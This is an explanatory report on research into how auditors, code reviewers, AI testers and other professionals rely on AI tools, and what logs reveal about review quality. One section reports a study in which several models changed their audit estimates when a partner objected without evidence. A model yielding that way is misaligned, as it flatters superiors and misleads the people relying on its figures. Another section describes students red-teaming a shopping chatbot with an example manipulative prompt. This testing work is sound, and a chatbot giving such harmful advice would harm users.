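*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), explains how a poor query could weaken an audit. In one of its examples, an auditor asks for a summary of a complex document without saying what matters, and the tool shortens the crucial parts as much as the rest. In another, she asks the tool to assess a company's controls one by one, then combine the results. Because she doesn't ask about weaknesses that the controls share, the overall assessment is too favourable. In a third, she uploads last year's memo as background, and the tool relies on outdated facts.

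These examples are hypothetical, but the third resembles a known problem. CPIA, an accountancy website, lists over-reliance on the previous year's approach among the causes of poor audits in the FRC's 2026 review of audit quality. A tool that starts from last year's memo could make that habit harder to notice.

Chatbots may also affect which issues auditors raise with colleagues. In the experiment *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me*, auditors were more likely to speak up about an audit issue when they used a generative AI chatbot, especially if they worked remotely. When the issue had no effect on the audit, the chatbot made them less likely to raise it. The chatbot therefore seems to have helped them choose which issues to raise.

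Whether junior auditors challenge the AI may depend on their firm. *Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI* draws on interviews and written answers from seven junior auditors in Sweden. Those whose firms kept encouraging skepticism felt confident challenging the AI's output. Where guidance stopped after the initial training, whether auditors challenged it depended on their disposition. The sample is too small to show how common either situation is, but the finding suggests that one course on automation bias may not be enough. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training and still accepted many of ChatGPT's errors.

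### When the AI contradicts management

An auditor who rejects an AI's challenge to management's figure is siding with management, though the rejection may look like scepticism. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments to management's estimates when the contradictory evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. This is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice from a computer more than the same advice from a person.

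The experiment in the working paper *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* involved 170 senior auditors from the Big 4, the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. They reviewed a fictional bank's allowance for loans that borrowers might not repay. Evidence from their own firm suggested that the bank had overvalued the property securing its loans and so had overstated its earnings by $28 million.

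All the auditors saw the same evidence, and the firm endorsed it in the same terms. Half learned that the evidence came from human specialists, and half that it came from an AI system. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In one version its staff used their judgement and a variety of methods, and in the other they applied market data uniformly.

| Source of the contradictory evidence | Average adjustment when management relied on staff judgement | Average adjustment when management used uniform market data |
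|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1 million | $19.8 million |
| AI system | $19.9 million | $11.2 million |

When management had used market data, auditors proposed 71% of the full $28 million adjustment if human specialists had contradicted management, but only 40% if the AI had. When management had relied on staff judgement, it made no significant difference whether the specialists or the AI had contradicted management.

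The uniform method looked more objective than it was, because management had chosen the two most favourable of three property price indices. Changing one index could alter the value of every loan's security. Auditors rated management's evidence more highly when the method was uniform, whether a person or an AI had contradicted that evidence. But they made smaller adjustments as a result only when the AI had contradicted it.

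The pattern in the table is less certain than the individual figures suggest. The researchers excluded 29 of the original 199 auditors because they could not correctly say where the firm's evidence came from or how management had made its estimate. With all 199 included, the finding that the source mattered more when management used market data was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, and the study predates ChatGPT, so auditors who use a chatbot every day may be less wary of AI than these participants were.

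How a firm describes its tool can also affect how much auditors rely on it. Gies Business' *Study* (2025), an article from the University of Illinois's business school, describes two experiments by Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla on valuing a patent, the first with experienced auditors and the second with people who had business degrees. Each participant saw an estimate from either a learning algorithm, which updates itself as new information arrives, or a static one. Participants relied more on the learning algorithm than on the static one when the patent's value was highly uncertain, but the difference was much smaller when the value was less uncertain.

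The article gives no sample sizes, no effect sizes and no indication that the learning algorithm was more accurate. Participants may have assumed that an adaptive algorithm would work better in an unpredictable case. That can be true, but a system that keeps changing is harder to document because the auditor may not be able to reproduce the estimate she relied on.

### A threat to the auditor's own expertise

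Experienced auditors may discount AI partly because it makes them feel their own skills count for less. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that tested this idea. Highly experienced auditors ranked their professional skills, usually putting analytical thinking near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their strongest skill, and others about the importance of their weakest.

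Next, the auditors assessed a discount rate, the percentage that converts future income into a present value. Management had chosen an aggressive rate, and a valuation specialist pointed this out in every version of the case. The versions differed only in how much the specialist relied on AI. Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave the advice less weight when the specialist relied heavily on AI. They also thought the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill did not give the advice less weight when the specialist relied heavily on AI.

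The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work, according to Moone (2026) in *Study*. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill gave AI-based advice more weight than the neutral group did. Moone reports that the team recruited auditors through major firms in the Netherlands and ran the experiments in person with pen and paper, which makes distraction an unlikely explanation. Neither article reports the number of participants or effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much a firm would gain from the writing exercise.

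A larger concern is that the specialist was right in every version, so auditors who gave the advice more weight were bound to do better. The writing exercise may make them follow AI-based advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Before adopting the exercise, a firm would want to know whether auditors who had just written about their strengths also accepted more of an AI's mistakes.

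### An estimate made before or after management's figure

Auditors can also protect themselves from management's influence by working out their own estimate, depending on when they do it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, acknowledges that making an independent estimate probably reduces bias. *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence of Management* tested this and found that auditors who formed their own estimate after learning what management preferred were less biased by that preference, while those who formed their estimate first remained susceptible to it.

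The paper attributes the result to recency, the tendency to give more weight to whatever one considered last. An invented calculation for the manufacturer shows how this could work. Suppose payment records point to an allowance of $2 million, management wants $850,000, and the auditor gives 70% of the weight to the later figure. She ends up at about $1.2 million if she works out her own figure before seeing management's, and at about $1.7 million if she sees management's first.

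When a supplementary experiment removed the independent estimate, the order effect reversed, and auditors gave more weight to what they had seen first. The paper suggests that working out an estimate changes how people process the information.

This complicates the advice to judge first. If recency also applied to AI advice, a reviewer who recorded her own estimate and then opened the tool's answer would finish with the tool's figure freshest in her mind. Seeing the tool's answer last doesn't always sway a reviewer, since the veterinary radiologists who judged first hardly changed anything afterwards. But they were deciding whether findings were present on an X-ray, and no client wanted a particular answer. The audit experiment tested the effect of management's preference, not an AI's recommendation, so neither study settles what an auditor would do with a chatbot's estimate.

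An auditor who judges first could guard against recency by returning to her own evidence at the end. For the manufacturer's allowance, she could estimate the figure from payment records, read management's explanation and the tool's estimate, and then rework her own figure from the records before deciding. Nobody appears to have tested this sequence. It would add work to every estimate, so a firm might use it only where management has the most to gain. Seeing management's figure at the start is hard to avoid because it is in the accounts she is auditing, but she need not worry much about that.

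### When the auditor disputes the tool's figure

An auditor may disagree with an AI's estimate and tell it so. Wang tested how models respond to such challenges in the manufacturer's case and five similar ones. Each model played a senior associate on the audit team and estimated an allowance or reserve. Someone then told it, without new evidence, that its figure was too high or too low. Under the standards, an auditor should not change an estimate because of a client's unsupported objection, and Wang argues that a colleague's objection should change it only if it comes with a new reason.

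The table shows how often five of the twelve model settings changed their estimates. Each percentage comes from 36 trials, and the neutral message shows how much the answers varied without a challenge. Management's figure was always the lower one, so a "too high" challenge pushes the model towards that figure.

| Model | Neutral message | Audit partner says "too high" | Audit partner says "too low" | Client's finance chief says "too high" | Client's finance chief says "too low" |
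|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low setting | 3% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, low setting | 0% | 17% | 94% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25% | 94% | 100% | 42% | 33% |

In most settings, the AI's estimate changed little under pressure from the client but shifted under pressure from the partner, at least when the partner wanted a more cautious figure. When the partner called Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimate too high, it fell by an average of 20% of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. On the manufacturer's $1.1 million gap, that would be about $220,000. GPT-6 Astra's estimates hardly changed, no matter who applied the pressure.

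Wang cites experiments in which client pressure reduced the adjustments that human auditors proposed, and others in which a superior's instruction made them more willing to sign off a misstated balance. An AI whose advice does not change under client pressure could therefore help an auditor who finds that pressure hard to resist. But if she types the finance director's objection as though it were her own, the model may treat it as a colleague's opinion and change its advice, though Wang did not test this.

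When the partner's challenge also hinted at a promotion, the models revised less, and many described the hint as a threat to independence. Part of this reduction came from adding text of any kind. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved by 25% of the gap after the plain challenge, 10% when the message included irrelevant added text, and 2% when it hinted at a promotion.

The models were playing an employee, not advising an auditor, and could behave differently as advisers. Still, a senior auditor who tells a chatbot that its estimate looks too high is in much the same position as the partner. If the chatbot then agrees, she has gained no evidence, and presenting the revised estimate as independent support would make her file misleading. Wang recommends allowing such a revision only when the challenger supplies new evidence. The auditor could follow that rule by entering the payment records that make her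 doubt the estimate and keeping both of the chatbot's answers on file.

### Confidence scores in accounting software

A field study of AI-based accounting software looked at accountants who prepare companies' books rather than audit them. It used data from 79 small and mid-sized firms, covering hundreds of thousands of transactions. AI use was associated with 12% more detail in the general ledger, the main record of a company's transactions, and with closing the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Accountants who used AI also supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as client communication and quality checks.

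The software attached a confidence score to its output. Experienced accountants were selective about what they left to the AI, and they stepped in more when the score was low. A low score gives them a reason to check an entry they might otherwise have accepted, but the score can't help them catch errors that the software rates with high confidence.

The firms and accountants who adopted AI may already have been better organised, so the software may not have caused all of these differences. More detail and a faster close also don't show that the entries were correct. A more detailed ledger may give an auditor more to test, but she still has to check whether the recorded sales took place. She also has to be sceptical of the software, since a high confidence score from a client's system is no more proof of a transaction than the finance director's assurance.

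### Whether firms measure the effect on audit quality

In a 2024 survey by the international forum of audit regulators, cited by Noma, 88% of member authorities said they frequently saw automated tools used to test journal entries, and 55% said the same of risk assessment. The figures include ordinary data analysis as well as AI.

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact" of automated tools. It drew on what the UK's largest firms told the FRC in 2024: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. Firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One also compared usage with targets, which could reward teams for opening a tool even if it didn't help.

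All six firms tested tools before releasing them, but only two recorded a tool's limitations in the approval documents. The others said they covered limitations in training and guidance where relevant. The review examined tools that assess risk or gather audit evidence. It left out the general chatbots firms were then introducing to help staff work faster, so it provides little evidence about how firms oversee the queries auditors type. The firms' practices may have improved since 2024.

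The FRC's 2026 guidance goes further, telling firms to monitor AI tools continuously for unexpected behaviour and to assess any effect on audit quality, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as a statement of good practice, not a response to identified deficiencies. That is mildly reassuring, but if firms don't measure the effect of their tools, neither they nor the regulator can easily tell when a tool has contributed to a poor audit.

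Clients' opinions are a weak substitute. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reports a survey on audits of 2024 accounts in which half of finance leaders said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit. Finance leaders can judge whether an audit was quick and well organised, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the auditor was sceptical enough about their figures.

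Using AI on one task could also affect the quality of an auditor's other work. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on this possibility. Auditors would either do a loan-loss task themselves or prompt a generative AI to do it. The first experiment would then measure junior auditors' motivation, and the second would test more senior auditors' judgement on a different task.

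Holmstrom and Peters predict that giving the first task to AI will reduce auditors' motivation and make their later judgements worse. They also plan to test a remedy, in which auditors rank what makes their work rewarding before they continue. Their proposal reports no results. If they are right, a firm that checked only the work its auditors had given to AI would miss the resulting errors, which would be in the work the auditors did themselves.

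## How do engineers use AI when they review code and systems?

A software engineer can run a program to see whether it works, whereas an auditor often has no correct answer to check an estimate against. But tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, so many teams also use code review. A developer proposes a change, known as a pull request, and at least one colleague examines it before the team merges it into the shared code. The reviewer looks for faults and for code that will be hard to maintain, comments on any concerns, and then approves the change, rejects it or asks for another version. She also learns how the program is changing.

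Suppose a developer at an online shop rewrites the code that calculates refunds, and customers who paid with a discount voucher now get the full price back. Every test passes because none covers vouchers, so the reviewer has to spot the fault herself. An AI tool might point it out, or it might draw her attention to a badly named variable somewhere else.

### What reviewers use AI for

Developers produce more code when they write it with AI, so reviewers have more to read. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for code review, most of them at least half the time.

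The engineers most often used AI to understand a change and guide the review (79%), then to discuss and refine comments (67%). Fewer had AI write the comments: 46% posted a selection, 39% edited them first and 23% let the tool post them automatically. The security analysts who mostly asked GPT-4 about commands were also trying to understand the material they were working on.

Interviewees turned to AI more often when a change was large or complex, or when they didn't know that part of the program. When the code is unfamiliar, they may struggle to spot a wrong answer, as doctors may when they ask about other specialties. One interviewee avoided running AI reviews on colleagues' changes because whoever runs one has to check everything it reports.

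Of the developers asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But these are opinions from one company, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. Reviewers who used AI also reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with their workload than those who didn't, probably because busy reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

More than half of the developers (54%) also said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Newman and colleagues collected remedies for most of the problems developers described, but none for over-reliance.

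### An AI review upfront or on request

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of offering LLM help with code review at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten employees, mostly software engineers, each reviewed the same two changes from the company's code. Four were on the team that owned the code.

For one change, an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini gave reviewers a summary and a list of possible problems before they started. For the other, it answered only when asked, and the researchers encouraged reviewers to ask specific questions. The researchers rotated which change went with which version, so that an easier change would not favour one version.

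Participants generally preferred the AI's upfront review to asking it questions, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, where the review saved them from working out the purpose of the change. Some said they would rather ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted full control. Asking took some skill, and one participant wondered whether poorly worded questions had led to poor answers.

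Another participant feared getting "a bit colored" by the AI's list and missing other problems while focusing on it. This participant suggested instead asking the AI what the code does, looking for problems without its help, and then asking it whether there are any more.

Aðalsteinsson and colleagues observed the sessions and interviewed the participants, but they did not measure how many defects anyone found. One participant guessed that a team that now misses ten issues might miss only two with such a tool. The experiment can't test that guess, and the version people prefer may not be the one that helps them catch more defects.

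### Whether reviewers find more serious defects

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) did count defects. They planted 48 issues in small Python and Java programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of noughts and crosses, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 participants, nearly all of them working developers. Participants worked without AI in a third of the reviews and started from a GPT-4 review in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written that review themselves but presented it as AI output to simulate a much better tool.

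| Measure | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (average) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the developer's final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines that developers commented on (total) | 484 | 371 | 407 |

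Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues, but no more of the ones planted in the code. Two outside developers rated the planted issues as the most severe, at an average of 2.2 out of 3, and GPT-4's additional issues as the least severe, at 1.6, so the AI review mainly added minor points. Even the planted issues mostly concerned maintenance, such as duplicated code, and only some were outright bugs.

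The experiment was also small. Judging by the published figures, GPT-4's review could plausibly have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. The differences in time and confidence could also be due to chance, but there was no sign that AI saved time.

The developers mostly looked where the AI had pointed. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers kept most of what they were given. If they had also found half of the remaining issues, as they would have alone, they would have reported about 71%, but they reported 50%. Some of this shortfall may arise because people and GPT-4 probably both find the easy issues and miss the hard ones. But developers also added fewer issues of any kind, about 4.7 beyond those they kept from GPT-4, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. In the refund example, a reviewer who spends her time checking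 the AI's comments about variable names may never think about vouchers.

The complete review didn't save time either. Developers couldn't know it was complete and correct, so they still had to check each comment against the code.

GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers gave it a single general instruction. Newer tools can search the rest of the program and run the code before commenting, and the more issues they find, the less it matters that the reviewer's attention narrows. If the AI's review contained 90% of the serious issues, a reviewer who added nothing would still report many more than the 50% she finds alone. She would miss the other 10%, which may be the faults that depend on knowledge of the business, such as how the shop treats vouchers.

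Tufano and colleagues recommend using the AI's review only after a manual one, but they didn't test that order. The order makes most sense if people and AI notice different things, which they seem to do. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 739 comments by human reviewers on 240 pull requests and had ChatGPT-4 review the same pull requests. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the issues the humans had raised.

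The author could also run the AI review and fix the problems before anyone else looks at the code. One WirelessCar participant thought the tool would be more useful at that stage, and the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed rated a review step before the human review as the most helpful strategy. The reviewer would then see corrected code, without a list of comments to narrow her attention. But the survey measured only what developers find helpful, and the reviewer might read less carefully if she assumes that the AI has already caught the faults.

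### Speed and quality in a million pull requests

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied what happened when projects adopted AI reviewers. They analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code, between May 2022 and February 2026. They distinguished language models that only comment on a change from AI agents, which can also look up other parts of the project and run tools. They measured speed as the number of days from proposal to decision, divided by the size of the change.

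| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Change once agents took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Language models early and heavily | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Few language models, then agents rapidly | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

Part of the improvement may come from dividing review time by the size of the change. A two-day review counts as 10 days per 1,000 lines if the change is 200 lines long, but as 5 if it is 400. In the two groups of projects that sped up, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes. However, reviews that an agent started were less likely to take more than two days, whatever the size of the change, so some of the gain is probably real.

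When AI agents commented first or several took part, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the team merged the change. The review was quick, but the comment doesn't show how closely the person had read the code.

Reviews that a language model joined after people had commented were slower than reviews by people alone, and had a median of four human comments instead of two. The model may have prolonged the discussion, or people may have turned to it because the change was difficult. Observational data can't separate these explanations because developers choose which changes an AI reviews. For example, agents often started the reviews of routine maintenance.

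Zhong and colleagues adjusted for the type and size of the change, the author's experience and other factors, but they describe the results as associations. These associations varied between projects. Agent-started reviews were 37% less likely to be slow in projects that adopted AI gradually, but 39% more likely to be slow in projects that had adopted language models early.

The study provides even less evidence about quality, because Zhong and colleagues counted "review smells" rather than defects. These are warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a very large change. At least one smell appeared in 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone, and in 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI in the periods after projects had adopted it.

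Most of that gap comes from a single smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It appeared in 16% of reviews by people alone, 60% of those involving language models and 53% of those involving agents. A tool that comments on every change meets this definition automatically, so the higher count doesn't show that more faults got through. Relying on one AI reviewer could still be a problem, since any blind spot it has would affect every change.

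*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) comes closer to measuring outcomes. At a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If weaker reviews had let more faults through, developers should have had to undo or repair more changes. The study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is reassuring about faults that people notice quickly, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

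### Testing AI systems for failures

Some engineers review AI systems by trying to make them fail. A tester might tell a shopping chatbot that her mother can't afford diabetes medication and ask which supplements to buy instead. If the chatbot recommends one, the tester reports a safety failure and rates its severity.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI help changes this work. In February 2026, 71 students on a university course tested a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it. About half started with the help and the rest without it. Most had never done such testing, so they may have relied on AI more than professionals would. One AI tool suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. The tools and the chatbot all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

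With AI help, the students' average success rate at making the chatbot fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The suggested messages were optional, and 21 students wrote all their own messages, 33 sent only suggested ones, and 17 did both.

| Who wrote the message | Messages that made the chatbot fail |
|---|---|
| Student, working without AI help | 11 of 248 (4.4%) |
| Student, with AI help available | 17 of 132 (12.9%) |
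| AI tool | 34 of 178 (19.1%) |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Students also did better with their own messages when AI help was available, perhaps because the suggestions taught them new tactics. Several said the suggestions gave them ideas when they had none. But six said the suggestions anchored them, including one who began writing messages in a similar style.

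The students relied more heavily on AI when they judged and reported the results. When the AI flagged a failure, they recorded the same severity as the AI 81% of the time and the same type of failure 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 draft reports unchanged. One student admitted not spending much time thinking about the reports when working with AI.

Agreement this high is a concern because the AI probably flagged too much. It reported a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, while the study counted only 51 as successful attacks. The study therefore didn't count at least 224 of the flagged exchanges as successful, yet the students kept the AI's label for most of them. The study may have applied a stricter standard than the students, since even without AI help they rated more exchanges as serious than it counted as successful. Still, some students complained that the tool reported harmless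 replies as failures.

The students didn't record their own severity rating before seeing the AI's, so some of the matches would have occurred anyway. The unedited reports are stronger evidence of reliance, because a student working alone is very unlikely to have written the same text. The median report was 16 words long without AI and 52 with it. A manager who receives the longer report could easily assume that the tester had thought harder about the failure.

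### Hazard analysis

Before a company sells a car, a medical device or a robot, its engineers do a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the product could hurt someone and decide how to prevent each one. The most serious mistake they can make is to leave a hazard off the list, because then nobody designs a safeguard against it.

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) proposes that engineers ask a language model questions during the analysis and review its answers. One such question is "How might a failure of {X} contribute to {hazard Y} occurring?" For example, an engineer could ask how a failed sensor might cause a robot to drop a patient. The answer could reveal a cause she had overlooked, but it is less likely to reveal a hazard she hasn't thought of, because her question already names one. She would also need to ask more openly what else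 could go wrong.

Most research since then has scored what models write. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several results. Diemert and Weber found that 64% of a model's answers contained useful information. In another study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions ChatGPT-4 listed. In a test of four leading models on hazards in industrial processes, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. These studies used different tasks and models, so their figures don't show a trend.

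Other projects build tools or tests. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, checked their software against hazard analyses engineers and researchers had already completed, and reported high accuracy. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of this literature, describes systems that split the analysis into smaller steps, such as extracting hazards and deriving safety requirements. *SAFARI* (2026) tests several leading models on real hazard analyses from the car industry, including how they rate each risk. It notes that earlier work consisted mainly of case studies or concerned particular systems.

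All of this measures the model's output. No published trial appears to have compared safety engineers working with and without AI help. Research on code review includes large surveys, records of real projects, and at least one controlled experiment on defects, though that experiment was small and used an old model. In hazard analysis, there are only theoretical answers to even basic questions, such as whether engineers miss more hazards when they start from an AI's list.

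Siddique theorizes that an engineer who starts from the AI's list may adopt its definition of a hazard, spend most of her time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard that she alone has found. Her managers may also cut the time allowed because the AI produced a draft in minutes. Siddique guesses, based on research into other kinds of automation, that checking would take up 60% to 70% of the engineer's effort. The code review experiment supports the general idea, since developers who received GPT-4's list added fewer issues of their own.

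Siddique's claim that these effects do far more harm when multiplied than when added is less convincing. Suppose each of the first three took away a fifth of the engineer's ability to find what the AI missed. Multiplying the effects would leave her with 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51% of that ability. That is a loss of 49%, compared with 60% from adding them. The harm could exceed the sum only if the effects made one another worse, which could happen if, for example, a shorter deadline left the engineer no time to look beyond the AI's list.

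As one remedy, Siddique proposes that the engineer write her own list and then ask the AI what is missing. But the AI might repeat her thinking, as GPT-4 often did with physicians' diagnoses. Siddique also describes a safer but slower arrangement where engineers and the AI work separately and a lead engineer combines their lists.

A trial of these arrangements would be harder to run than one on code, because researchers can't easily plant hazards or know when a list of them is complete. The right rating for a hazard also depends on where people use the product. In Siddique's example, an unexpected movement of a robot's arm is a minor hazard in a supervised factory but a critical one in the home of someone with dementia. Researchers could give engineers the original designs of products that later caused accidents and count how many of the known causes the engineers identify with and without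 AI. But companies usually keep their accident records private, and the well-known cases might already be in a model's training data.

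## What can a record of queries tell a supervisor about the quality of a review?

A supervisor may not learn of a missed cancer or hazard for years, but can read a log of queries the same day. Suppose the GP's practice records everything she does in its chatbot. Her supervisor can see that she asked about the 58-year-old man at 10.14, opened one of the three sources in the reply and saved a diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome four minutes later.

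The log is good evidence of whether the GP followed procedure. If the practice requires a query before every decision not to refer, the supervisor can check whether she made one. By comparing the query with the patient's notes, he can also see that she left out the father's cancer. But he can't tell from the log whether the diagnosis was right.

### Six signals and what else could produce them

Each signal in a log has at least one reassuring or worrying interpretation and at least one other explanation.

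| Signal | What it could indicate | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Many queries | Thoroughness | Harder cases, gaps in knowledge, or requests to polish text |
| A decision soon after the answer | Acceptance without thought | A simple case, or one the reviewer had already worked out |
| Full case details in the query | Care over the question | Pasting in the notes to save time |
| Follow-up questions | Critical reading | Confusion, or asking until the tool agrees |
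| Sources opened | Checking the answer | Clicking without reading, or an unclear answer |
| A changed judgement | The tool caught an error | The reviewer gave up a correct judgement |

There is little evidence that how much a professional uses an AI tool shows how good a review was. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read for blood clots in the lungs. The AI gave unprompted alerts, and the researchers recorded how often radiologists hovered over them with the mouse. Radiologists who hovered over about 8% of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time, compared with 91% for those who hovered over 26% and 81% for those who hovered over 45%. The researchers suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts and the last group vetted them. A supervisor who saw only the 81% agreement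 rate could not tell these groups apart, or know whether the radiologists were right.

The time a reviewer takes is just as ambiguous a sign of quality. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court claims met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who hadn't responded. Those with an AI assistant spent over 25% less time on each requirement and were more accurate. But in *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), the fastest of three radiologists took less than half as long per chest X-ray as the other two and accepted 67% of the AI's false alarms, compared with 8% for the others. The study had only three readers and apparently only 12 false alarms, so the gap could come from differences between individuals rather than from speed.

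The amount of case detail in a query has not predicted performance either. Siden and colleagues found no link between how physicians entered a case and their scores.

Opening sources seems more likely to matter, but counting clicks can mislead. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gave 192 US adults without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could open the links in them or search the web. People randomly assigned to see the model's uncertainty marked on separate parts of its reasoning opened fewer links and searched less than those who saw no such marks, yet the two groups were right about equally often (65% and 66%). The marks may have made up for the missing checks by helping people judge the answer without leaving the page. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling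 very confident, but got only half of them right.

A supervisor may learn more from which sources a reviewer opens than from how many. For example, seeing that the GP opened the referral guideline could be more informative than a count of five links. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on drafts containing wrong figures from company accounts. It corrected the draft in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure. This evidence is limited because the reviewer was not human, and a printed revenue figure settles a question more clearly than a medical article does.

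Whether a professional revises a judgment after seeing the AI's answer is also a weak signal of review quality. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who had rated teaching videos checked an AI's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so a log of revisions would look much the same in either case. Experts who noticed a problem often left their own rating unchanged, which may have been the correct response.

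### Can a log predict errors?

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to link behaviour during a chat with errors in the result. The researchers asked 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. Participants used a version of GPT-4 instructed to include plausible errors, and a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

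The researchers divided each session into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar stretches, and compared the groups with how far the planted errors had affected each person's final answer. Several patterns stood out:

- When planning the trip, people who relied heavily on the model copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
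- People who spent the start of a task reading the instructions tended to keep fewer errors. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance.
- When ranking equipment, heavy reliers returned to the model's answer for each item. Others read it once and then did the ranking themselves.

Follow-up questions were not a reliable sign of scrutiny. In one pattern, which covered nine people, participants paused, typed and deleted text in the chat, and then adopted the model's wrong answer. The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, so further questions could not have exposed those errors. Someone reading the transcript might have taken these people for the most careful users. A reader could also mistake a careful user for a careless one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, notes that users may ask for evidence, dispute an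 answer or move on. A GP who moves on may have accepted the answer, or she may have opened a guideline on another screen.

These patterns need testing on new people before anyone uses them to judge reviewers. Liu and colleagues started with 154 groups of similar behaviour and kept 54, partly because their over-reliance scores matched in data set aside for testing, which makes that match weaker evidence for the patterns. Only 18 of the 54 had clearly high or low over-reliance. The participants were doing everyday tasks, and the researchers had told them to use the model.

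Most of the useful signals came from mouse and keyboard activity, which an ordinary query log doesn't record. The log doesn't show whether the GP read the patient's notes first or rewrote the text she pasted. A supervisor would have to monitor her screen much more closely to find out. No published study appears to have shown that a log of professionals' queries alone predicts which of their reviews contain errors.

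### Confounding by difficulty

A supervisor who knows which decisions were correct might compare cases where reviewers consulted the tool with cases where they didn't. That comparison can make a helpful tool look harmful, because reviewers consult it more often on hard cases. Statisticians call this confounding, because difficulty affects both whether the reviewer consults the tool and whether she is right.

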